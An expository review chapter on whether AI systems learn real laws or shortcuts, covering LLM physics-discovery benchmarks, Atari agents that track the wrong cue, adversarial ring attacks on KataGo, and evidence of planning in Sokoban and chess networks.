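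As Wiemann and colleagues point out, a high score on GPQA shows that a model knows established science, not that it can discover anything new. To find a law that nobody has described to it, an agent has to decide what to measure, propose a formula, and look for cases where the formula might fail.

Both tasks differ from absorbing a law in training, which researchers tested in the lamp networks and in transformers trained on planetary orbits. A network that has absorbed a law may be unable to state it. An agent that infers a law by reasoning records it in its notes without changing its weights, so it has to start again if the notes are lost. A language model's ability to use Newton's law is therefore weak evidence about whether a network trained only on planetary positions would learn it. The orbit transformer's failures also don't show that a language model couldn't infer gravity from the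 same data.

### Working out an altered law

An experimenter who asks a language model to discover gravity can't easily tell whether it worked out the law or remembered it. Benchmarks therefore use simulated worlds with altered laws. In NewtonBench (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2026), an agent chooses input values, receives the output of a hidden formula, and has to identify the formula. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes the benchmark as having 324 tasks, with 27 in each of 12 areas of physics. The tasks in each area cover three levels of difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of complexity in the surrounding system.

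A law from another simulated world shows what such a task involves. In one scene designed by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, heavier objects fall more slowly. Their acceleration is

*a* = *g*₀ √(*m*₀/*m*),

where *g*₀ is normal gravity and *m*₀ = 1. An agent that can choose the mass might proceed as follows:

1. It drops an object of mass 1 and measures an acceleration of *g*₀, as in ordinary physics.
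2. It drops an object of mass 4 and measures *g*₀/2. In ordinary physics the acceleration wouldn't change, so the usual law is wrong.
3. It considers two formulas that fit both results, *a* = *g*₀/√*m* and the straight line *a* = *g*₀(7 − *m*)/6.
4. It drops an object of mass 9, because the two formulas disagree strongly there. The first predicts *g*₀/3 downwards, and the second predicts that the object will accelerate upwards.
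5. It measures *g*₀/3 and rejects the straight line. It then changes the height, colour and position of the object to check whether anything besides mass matters.

NewtonBench makes the last step easier because, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) explains, the agent already knows which variables are relevant. A judge decides whether the agent's formula has the right form, ignoring the values of constants, and a program separately compares the formula's predictions with the true outputs on new inputs. Frontier models at the time of the benchmark's release solved roughly 30% of the complex tasks, according to Wiemann and colleagues, and even slight noise in the measurements halved performance.

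### Good predictions and good explanations

In DiscoverPhysics, the agent must also find out what affects motion. Wiemann and colleagues built 22 worlds of moving particles with features such as invisible matter, extra dimensions, or a force that changes with time. In each round, the agent chooses where to place test particles, how fast they move and when to measure them. At the end, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. A world counts as solved if the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1 and the squared prediction error is below 10% of the variance in the particles' positions.

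| Model | Mean explanation score | Prediction error | Solved in one attempt | Solved within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Wiemann and colleagues stress that the model with the most accurate predictions did not have the best explanations. The gap between 0.61 and 0.59 is too small to support this, since each score has an uncertainty of about 0.03. The two models' improvement with more experiments is better evidence. GPT-5.5's explanations did not improve noticeably after four rounds, while its predictions kept improving. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on both up to 16 rounds. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants.

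An agent's choice of experiments can limit both scores. In one failed attempt, the agent measured at too few different times to detect that the force changed, and better reasoning about those measurements could not have revealed it. The two strongest models did better with experiments they chose themselves than with random ones, while the open models did about equally well with either.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that made accurate predictions from an incorrect formula. The system had to find how several conditions affect the speed of a chemical reaction. It found the true law but multiplied it by three unnecessary factors, including one for acidity. The formula still passed, with an error of 0.033 against a limit of 0.05. Murphy judges such systems by their predictions for new experiments, because different mechanisms can make the same predictions. This is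 reasonable if the test experiments are varied enough to expose a wrong formula.

### When the familiar law is wrong

*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared how models handled original and altered versions of 20 classical laws and 24 relationships from papers published between April and September 2026. To succeed, a model had to predict accurately and give the exact formula.

Given four fixed observations, the nine models often recovered the original classical laws but never an altered one. When they chose their own experiments, the best success rate on the altered classical laws was only 1.7%. On altered versions of the newly published relationships, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 9.7% to 16.7% when it chose its own experiments.

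Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws keep models from accepting unfamiliar ones. The tests with four observations can't establish this. A model that knows the usual law may need the data only to confirm it or fit a constant, but countless altered formulas fit the same four points. Lack of data is a weaker explanation for the low score when models chose their own experiments.

Many of GPT-6 Astra's failures were close in one sense. In 48% of them, the main problem was that it had not recovered the exact formula, and the researchers observe that strong models tend to fit polynomials instead of looking for a physically motivated law. For the falling objects above, a model could replace 1/√*m* with

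1 − (*m* − 1)/2 + 3(*m* − 1)²/8.

This polynomial is accurate to within 0.3% at a mass of 1.2, but at a mass of 4 it predicts almost three times normal gravity when the correct value is half of normal. Like a local rule, it works only near the cases used to fit it.

The opposite failure, good explanations with poor predictions, also occurred. On altered versions of the new relationships, GPT-5.6 Terra's explanations averaged 0.815 out of 1 when it chose its own experiments, but its predictions averaged only 0.060. An agent can correctly say that the output falls as the mass rises without having a usable formula.

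### Exploring without a task

Scientists often have to notice that something is odd before they can investigate it. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested whether language models can do this. They placed the models in simulated rooms containing balls and boxes, and told them only to explore freely and report what they learned. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one physical law was different. The models could push, throw and hold objects, and could build devices such as pendulums and weighing platforms. Each model had up to 100 turns per room.

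A report counted as a discovery only if it correctly identified the altered law and made no claims that the experiments did not support. The table shows four of the 12 models.

| Model | Correct law | All claims supported | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% |

Only GPT-6 Astra made a discovery by this standard. Claude Opus 5 made none, although it identified the altered law almost as often as GPT-6 Astra. One unsupported claim fails a whole report, and Claude may have had more to make claims about because it used more than twice as many turns. The only judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, which is an OpenAI model like GPT-6 Astra, and no human checked its decisions.

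GPT-6 Astra's best runs show experimental reasoning. In one room, a red and a blue ball swapped colours when they collided. This could mean that the balls exchange colours, or that each ball flips to the other colour. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls, which should stay red if they exchange colours and turn blue if they flip. They stayed red. In another room, a red ball began to move by itself while GPT-6 Astra was holding a blue one. It abandoned its planned test to investigate, and found that a push or throw switches off a constant force on the red ball for a fixed time. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement but continued with its original plan.

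More often, GPT-6 Astra found only part of the law. One report showed that the red balls the model had tested attracted each other, but not how the force depended on distance or whether it applied to other red balls. Raising the limit to 500 turns didn't help, because the model still stopped after about 40. When the model couldn't build devices, its discovery rate fell to 4.8%.

When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each room, its success rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%. Some of its failures were therefore due to not knowing what to look for, but it still failed most of the time with this help.

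The models also described false anomalies or gave unsupported explanations in 13 of the 36 reports from the room with ordinary physics. For example, DeepSeek Flash concluded that a grey tile was more slippery than the rest of the floor because a ball travelled further on it after an equal push. The tile was only decoration, and the ball had already been moving before each push.

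## Game-playing agents that win by shortcuts

A judge can check the reasons of a language model that has to report what it found after exploring a room, but an agent trained only by reward gives no report. It only has to score points, and a shortcut may be enough for that. Video games are a good place to look for shortcuts because an experimenter can change one part of a game and see whether a trained agent still plays well.

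### Following the wrong object in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball. To play well, an agent must move its paddle to the height where the ball will arrive. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that trained agents instead lined up their paddle with the opponent's.

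This works because the built-in opponent always moves towards the ball's height, with a small delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%. If the ball is at height 60 and the opponent's paddle is at 58, an agent that moves to 58 will still return the ball. The ball's image also flickers, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue. The two heights almost always move together in ordinary play, just as the two inputs of the linear model described earlier always did in its training data.

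The researchers noticed the shortcut in an agent whose decisions they could read. In this agent, one program lists the objects on the screen and their positions, another computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and a decision tree picks the action. In their example, the tree's choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

They then tested this agent and ordinary deep networks, which learn from screen pixels, against an invisible opponent that played as usual. Both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. That result alone is ambiguous, because a screen with a missing paddle is unlike anything in training and might disrupt a network for other reasons.

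A better test keeps every object visible and breaks only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball. In one altered version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used it to test agents trained with six learning algorithms. Five went from winning to losing heavily. The DQN agent's score, for example, fell from 19 to −15, and the PPO agent's fell from 18 to −15. The IMPALA agent's score only fell from 9 to 6, so the shortcut is not inevitable.

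### Why the attention maps looked reassuring

An importance map shades the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. For the Pong agents, these maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, the objects a sensible player would watch.

An importance map shows which parts of the image the network is sensitive to, but not how it uses that information. One agent might take its target height from the ball and use the opponent's position to plan a shot. Another might take its target height from the opponent and use the ball only for timing. Both could produce the same map. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to test them with the ball and the opponent's paddle at different heights.

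Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects before training. The new agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible, which showed that information about the ball was enough to win. They used steep shots that the opponent struggled to return.

### Making Atari games easier

Pong is one game with one known cue, so Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, a set of 224 variations on 33 Atari games, to test more widely. The variations work by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game runs. Most are meant to be no harder than the original, because a drop in score on a harder game could simply reflect the difficulty.

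The table shows some results for agents trained with PPO and IMPALA. None of the agents was trained on the altered games.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | The agent's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout | All blocks turn red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
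| Kangaroo | Monkeys and coconuts disappear | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner | Flying enemies stand still | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

The researchers also recruited about 130 people to play 15 of the games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes to set a baseline, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. To compare scores across games, the researchers calculated

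change = [(*A*′ − *R*′) − (*A* − *R*)] / |*A* − *R*|,

where *A* is the player's score, *R* is the score from random play, and ′ marks the altered game. If random play scores −20 in both versions of Pong, DQN's fall from 19 to −15 is a change of −87%, and IMPALA's fall from 9 to 6 is a change of −10%.

People scored higher on the altered versions of 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the alteration adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. IMPALA was the most robust of the deep agents, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

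### Agents that receive object positions

A network that learns from pixels must find the objects before it can use them, so some of these failures might come from poor vision. Blüml and colleagues therefore tested agents whose input already picked out the objects. As expected, colour changes had little effect on them. After the boxer turned red, the score of an agent whose input had the background removed fell only from 94 to 80.

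The performance of agents with decision trees, like the one that exposed the Pong shortcut, dropped by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But all the object-based agents had large drops on most of the games where the gameplay changed. An agent with correct object positions can still rely on the wrong object, as did the one that followed the opponent's paddle in Pong.

### Whether the comparison with people is fair

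People start these games already knowing that a boxer in a different colour is still a boxer and that a stationary car is safe to walk around, whereas the networks had seen only one colour scheme and moving traffic. The study therefore measures what people knew beforehand as well as what they learned from the game.

The comparison also favours people in other ways. They could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the altered game, while the networks' weights stayed fixed. They also all played the original game first, after very little practice, so some of their improvement on the altered game may come from practice rather than from the game becoming easier.

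Unfamiliar input makes results from the recoloured games hard to interpret. A network that no longer detects its own boxer will play badly however well it has learned how punches work. Its failure shows that it can't read the state from the new picture, but provides little evidence about whether it has learned the transition rule.

Changes to the gameplay are hard to interpret for a different reason. They alter the transition rule. In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a busy road. When the researchers stopped all the cars, DQN's score fell from 27 to 6 in one version and to 0 in another. An agent could have learned exactly how the cars move and still wait forever for a stationary one to drive on. In Kangaroo, trained agents tend to collect points by punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys takes away their main source of points, although a player can still score by climbing to the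 kangaroo's child.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The evidence is strong in Pong, where researchers identified the cue, explained why it works in training, and disrupted it while leaving every object on the screen. In most of the other games, nobody has identified the cue. The drops in performance there show that the agents learned something narrow, but not what it was.

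### Capture and liberties in Go

Even the best programs for the board game Go have a systematic weakness, though they have had far more training than these agents and play far better than any person in ordinary games. Small networks and little training may therefore not fully explain the agents' failures.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 × 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and a chain of two has six. When a player fills the last liberty of an opposing chain, the whole chain comes off the board.

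An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. Much of the skill in Go is judging, many moves ahead, whether a group can make two eyes, connect to a safe group, or capture the stones around it.

The weakness concerns groups that form a large ring, surrounding some of the opponent's stones and connecting back to themselves. If the opponent also surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties, the ring dies like any other group. Rings around a single-point eye are common and cause no trouble, but large rings in danger are rare.

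### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and a search then examines many continuations before each move. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another network solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023).

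Researchers first trained an attacker that got the Go program KataGo to end games too soon under a computer scoring rule. A ban on early passing stopped this attack, so they trained a new attacker against the patched program. It learned to build a small group that looked dead, let KataGo surround the group with a ring of stones, and then slowly surround the ring.

This attacker won every game when KataGo played without search. It won 97% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 82% when KataGo searched a million positions per move and 72% when it searched ten million. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often didn't change until one move before KataGo lost the ring.

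The attacker is a weak player. It ranked as a novice on a public Go server, and amateurs beat it. People can also use its method without a computer. A Go expert on the research team won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Others have since used ring attacks to beat several other top programs.

Search helps less than one might expect because the network guides it. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search barely explores moves that would save it. The attacker also learned to set up captures that lay further ahead. When KataGo searched 1,600 positions per move, the ring could be captured about 6 moves after the last chance to save the game. When it searched ten million, the gap was about 8 moves. In five positions that KataGo had misplayed with a million positions per move, it still chose a losing move when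 the researchers let it search a billion.

### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues investigated what KataGo was reacting to by building pairs of positions that differed in only one or two stones. The ring of stones was complete in one position and broken in the other. The change altered the score by at most a point and did not affect the best move, the number of liberties or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently.

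Each layer of the network has 256 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. In the 26th layer, two or three channels differed across the whole board depending on whether the ring was complete. No earlier layer had a comparable difference. Moving a stone did not have this effect when the ring was broken in both positions. A later version of KataGo that had trained on rings differed from the original in the same channels.

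These channels therefore respond to the ring even when it makes no difference to the game. It is less clear whether they cause the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues suggest that the error may begin in earlier layers, and they leave editing the channels to later work.

### Counting around a loop

KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the online discussion *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network was convolutional, which means that in each layer every point on the board mainly exchanges information with its immediate neighbours. A natural way to count a chain's liberties in such a network is to pass a running total from stone to stone:

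total passed on = total received + liberties next to this stone.

If three stones in a row have 1, 0 and 2 liberties beside them, the running totals are 1, 1 and 3. The last total is correct as long as no liberty touches two of the stones. The method works on any chain without loops, even if it branches, because every path ends.

When a running total of liberties passes from stone to stone around a ring, it never reaches an end. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has three liberties. After 20 steps, the total is back where it started and equals 3. If it keeps going, it reaches 6 after 40 steps and 9 after 60, and the ring looks much safer than it is. To avoid this error, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted.

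Wu estimates that dangerous large rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a method that handles them brings little benefit in training. The calculation by Marty and colleagues described earlier implies that a correction that helps with one example in a thousand needs a thousand times as much data to be worthwhile as one that helps equally with every example.

This account fits Wu's finding that the misjudgement goes away when the surrounding group no longer forms a complete ring, even if the inner group is still trapped. He is more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

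However, a separate program already supplies KataGo's network with liberty counts, so the network doesn't need to work out how many liberties a ring currently has. If double counting is the cause, it probably affects a broader judgement of safety, such as how many eyes the group has or could make.

### A missing concept or a faulty computation

KataGo mostly judges large groups correctly, but closing a gap in a ring of stones is enough to make it misjudge the group. If it had no concept of a connected group, it should misjudge large groups of every shape. This suggests that its computation treats stones as connected but goes wrong on loops.

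KataGo's network seems to judge large groups imprecisely in general and very badly when they form rings. Partway through training, the attacker beat KataGo by trapping large groups that had few liberties left and were usually not rings. KataGo sometimes filled one of a group's last two liberties itself. This method worked only when KataGo played without search, and the attacker won almost no games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

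A language-based Go agent has a more basic gap. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested it on pairs of positions where the same move leaves a group with exactly one liberty in one position but not the other. The agent judged both positions correctly in 14.6% of pairs and answered "one liberty" for both in 58.1%. It seems to react to features that are common when a group has few liberties, without reliably counting them.

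### Three defences

Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included some games that start from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved program, and the attacker began to win again, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first, they trained the program against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the new program, for nine rounds. For the second, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly instead of passing information between neighbours. The table shows how well ring attackers did after training against each program. The 27% figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in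 Go*.

| Program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

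The defences did make attacks harder, but after the nine rounds, an attacker that started from an early version without the ring strategy still learned to capture rings. Its training took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program. It won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the program examined 4,096.

The transformer also loses, so passing information only between neighbours can't be the whole cause. The double-counting account could still be right, since a transformer could also learn to add up local totals. Both kinds of program learned by playing against themselves, and large rings are rare in those games, so the training games are a likely common cause. This would fit the training-conditions view.

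KataGo's activity clearly distinguishes a complete ring from a broken one, so Tseng and colleagues' claim that the best Go programs fail to represent ring shapes seems too strong for KataGo. But the programs do seem to lack a method that works on every ring. To a person, the rings in the nine rounds looked much alike, differing mainly in size, position and the shape of the stones inside, and none was much harder to defend against than the others. The program learned to handle the rings it had met but lost to new ones, as a system would if it added exceptions to a faulty rule instead of correcting it.

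KataGo gained transformer networks around August 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Stronger play in ordinary games doesn't show whether rings still fool the new networks, because rings fooled the 2022 version even though it was already far stronger than any person.

### What a win shows about the rules

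KataGo never had to learn the capture rule, because its search plays out moves with an exact program for the rules, which always removes the right stones. The network learned to predict where play under those rules will lead many moves later, and its predictions can be wrong even though the program applies the rules correctly.

Tseng and colleagues found an attack that involves no ring. In December 2023, it could lead KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo played as if it could recapture, but the recapture would have recreated an earlier position, which Go forbids. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids. The attack still won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

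A Go program that wins almost all its ordinary games can also miss a simple strategy. Wang and colleagues set up a board on which black can always win by a simple method. If white plays between two of black's groups, black connects them, and otherwise black connects any two groups. When KataGo played both sides, black lost 40% of the time. Black has to follow the method without a mistake, so small errors add up. If the method took 20 correct moves, an error rate of 2.5% per move would lose 40% of games.

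A high win rate shows that an agent's choices work in the positions its usual opponents lead it into. It is weak evidence of how the agent would play in other positions, especially if its training opponent was a copy of itself with the same blind spot, or a paddle that always followed the ball. Losses should be interpreted as carefully as wins, and so should TaxiGPT's wrong turns.

Comparing an agent's behaviour in two situations that differ in one respect is more informative than its wins or losses. Moving the opponent's paddle away from the ball should not change where a good Pong player moves its own paddle, and breaking a ring of stones should not change the evaluation of a Go position if every group's fate stays the same. Both changes sharply altered the agents' behaviour, which shows that it depended on the opponent's paddle position and on the ring.

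## Agents trained only on reward that plan ahead

The Pong agents could win by tracking the opponent's paddle because returning a ball takes only a quick reaction. Quick reactions are not enough in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Model-free agents can still learn to play Sokoban well, and studies of their internal activity provide the best evidence that training by reward can produce planning.

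### A definition and an agent to test

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define planning as forming possible sequences of future actions, judging them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the result. This definition doesn't require a separate simulator, but it excludes an agent that plays a long run of good moves by working out each one only when its turn comes. Such an agent could behave just like one that plans, so the researchers examined the network's activity.

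The agent is a recurrent network of a type called DRC. Its memory has three layers, each a grid that matches the 8 × 8 board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates all three layers three times before each move. It trained on 900,000 puzzles, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and for finishing, and a small penalty for every step. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of new puzzles.

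### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. For most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting that. They therefore used the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, and averaged it over the four directions and "never".

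| What the probe reads | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| A 3 × 3 patch of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| One square of the agent's memory (best layer) | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| A 3 × 3 patch of the agent's memory (best layer) | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The board is a weak baseline because nine squares rarely show where a box has to go, whereas the network can bring information from the whole board to each square of its memory. But Bush and colleagues also probed the network throughout its first 50 million training steps and found that most of the information appeared during that period, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the scores.

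The agent seems to store its plan as a map of arrows rather than a list of moves. Probes trained to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than the baseline, even though they could read a whole layer of memory.

### One puzzle from first plan to revision

The researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, which let them watch plans develop. In one kind of puzzle, a corridor 14 squares long has a box and a target at its far end. A second target is at the entrance, with a second box beside it, and the agent starts next to the second box.

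1. The agent first plans to push the nearby box onto the entrance target. This would earn a point immediately, but it would also seal the corridor.
2. A path for the agent appears at the far end of the corridor and grows back towards the entrance.
3. The path reaches the entrance target. The agent would now have to walk across the square it was about to fill.
4. The plan changes. The agent will push the nearby box out of the way and then enter the corridor.

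On its own, the agent pushes the box before the path reaches the entrance, and fails. It succeeds if the researchers first make it stand still for five turns, which they call thinking steps. The agent needs more thinking steps for longer corridors. To solve at least half the puzzles at each corridor length, it needed none for length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14.

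The probes show that the information spreading along the corridor is a path the agent could walk. This matters because the timing alone would not prove that the agent plans. A network that passed a simple warning from square to square would also take longer in a long corridor.

In other puzzles, the agent planned routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once, until they met. It also dropped routes that would not work. For example, when its first plan sent two boxes to the same target, it found another target for one of them. These examples suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, but the researchers designed the puzzles themselves and interpreted the plans by eye.

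### Redirecting the agent

To test whether the agent acts on its plan, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which it could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and it normally took the short one. They edited its memory by adding the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short path, and one arrow pointing into the long path. In the third layer, these edits made the agent solve the puzzle by the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. A similar test with a short and a long route for a box succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random edits. Box edits in the first layer were less reliable, succeeding 56.2% of the time compared with 31.5%.

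The edits marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. In the examples the researchers drew, its arrows changed to show a complete new plan.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested another DRC agent on much harder puzzles. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the planned direction of a push changed the box's movement as intended 49.3% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box. Some of the failures may therefore be evidence of planning, since the agent tended to avoid pushes that would make the puzzle unsolvable.

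### Walking in circles to gain time

Giving this agent six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. In normal play it can't stand still, but it sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops and concluded that the agent uses them to finish planning.

Most loops began in the first five steps, before the agent could do much damage. The agent's plan was worse at the start of a loop (an F1 score of 0.51) than at comparable moments elsewhere (0.68), and it improved faster during the loop. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. The researchers also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these agents replaced many of their loops with standing still. Confusion would not explain why most loops disappear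 when the agent has time to think, though a few may be accidents.

### How the weights build a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that much of the plan is readable without probes. Each of the three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and each number belongs to a channel that covers the whole board. In one channel, for instance, a high value on a square means that a box there will move right. Of the 96 channels, 59 carry parts of the plan. Clearing what these 59 had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while clearing 37 random plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

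The researchers then examined the weights that connect the channels, and pieced together how a plan forms:

1. The network places the first arrows next to boxes and targets.
2. An arrow pointing right strengthens the same arrow one square further right. Other weights extend paths backward from targets, and weaker ones allow turns.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path that runs into them and erase its last few steps. Another route can then take over.
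4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The third step is a simple form of judgement, which the researchers tested directly by making the negative values positive. After this change, the path behind those values stayed in place in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for the next few moves. In one puzzle, the agent's plan ran through a wall. This is stronger evidence that the agent evaluates plans than the examples from Bush and colleagues.

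In 2024 the same group concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search, meaning generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The later results show that partial routes do compete, but the agent does not always choose the one with the highest reward. In one test, the researchers started the agent with two unfinished routes for a box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent chose the longer one, although every extra step reduces the reward. It normally takes short routes because they connect first. So the agent checks whether a route works but doesn't seem to compare lengths.

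Four other networks, trained separately, developed similar channels and weights. Taufeeque and colleagues still can't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it picks.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer that represents each of the 64 squares separately. It chooses each move in a single pass through its 15 layers and still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

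Leela is weaker evidence that reward alone can produce planning than the Sokoban agent, which had no examples of search to copy. This Leela network learned from records of an earlier version's search. That search looked ahead using the exact rules of chess, so training pushed the network to predict the results of looking ahead.

The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then checkmates on h4. If Leela looks ahead, h4 should affect its choice of first move, even though nothing has happened there yet.

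They tested this with activation patching, copying one square's activity at a time from a slightly changed version of the position. The change strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. In the tenth layer, patching the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

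One attention head in the 12th layer often carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Blocking this connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the later move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Leela therefore seems to use what the piece could do after a move still two turns away.

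A probe could also predict that later move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network. Such a high score was possible because each puzzle has one best line and Leela had solved them all. The results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

### How far Leela looks, and when it ignores the answer

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to longer puzzles. He found effects from the fifth move (counting both players' moves) and weaker ones from the seventh, where probes did only slightly better than on a random network. The mechanism also depended on the type of puzzle. The head in the 12th layer mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less when the first three moves all went to different squares. Leela may therefore have several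 specialised routines for looking ahead instead of one for every position.

Cruz also found signs that Leela considers more than one line of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. Disrupting the squares involved in one promising line often made the network choose another.

Leela does not always play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to each layer's activity to see which move the network favoured there. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the right move but the final output was wrong. When they repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles, the future moves were still readable and affected the output much as before.

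In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favour safe play. Steering the network away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions. More aggressive play would be expected to help on puzzles full of sacrifices, so this figure is weak evidence about other positions. But together with the look-ahead tests, it suggests that Leela combines look-ahead with general habits of good play, and that these habits sometimes override the look-ahead.

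### Whether the plan rests on a general rule

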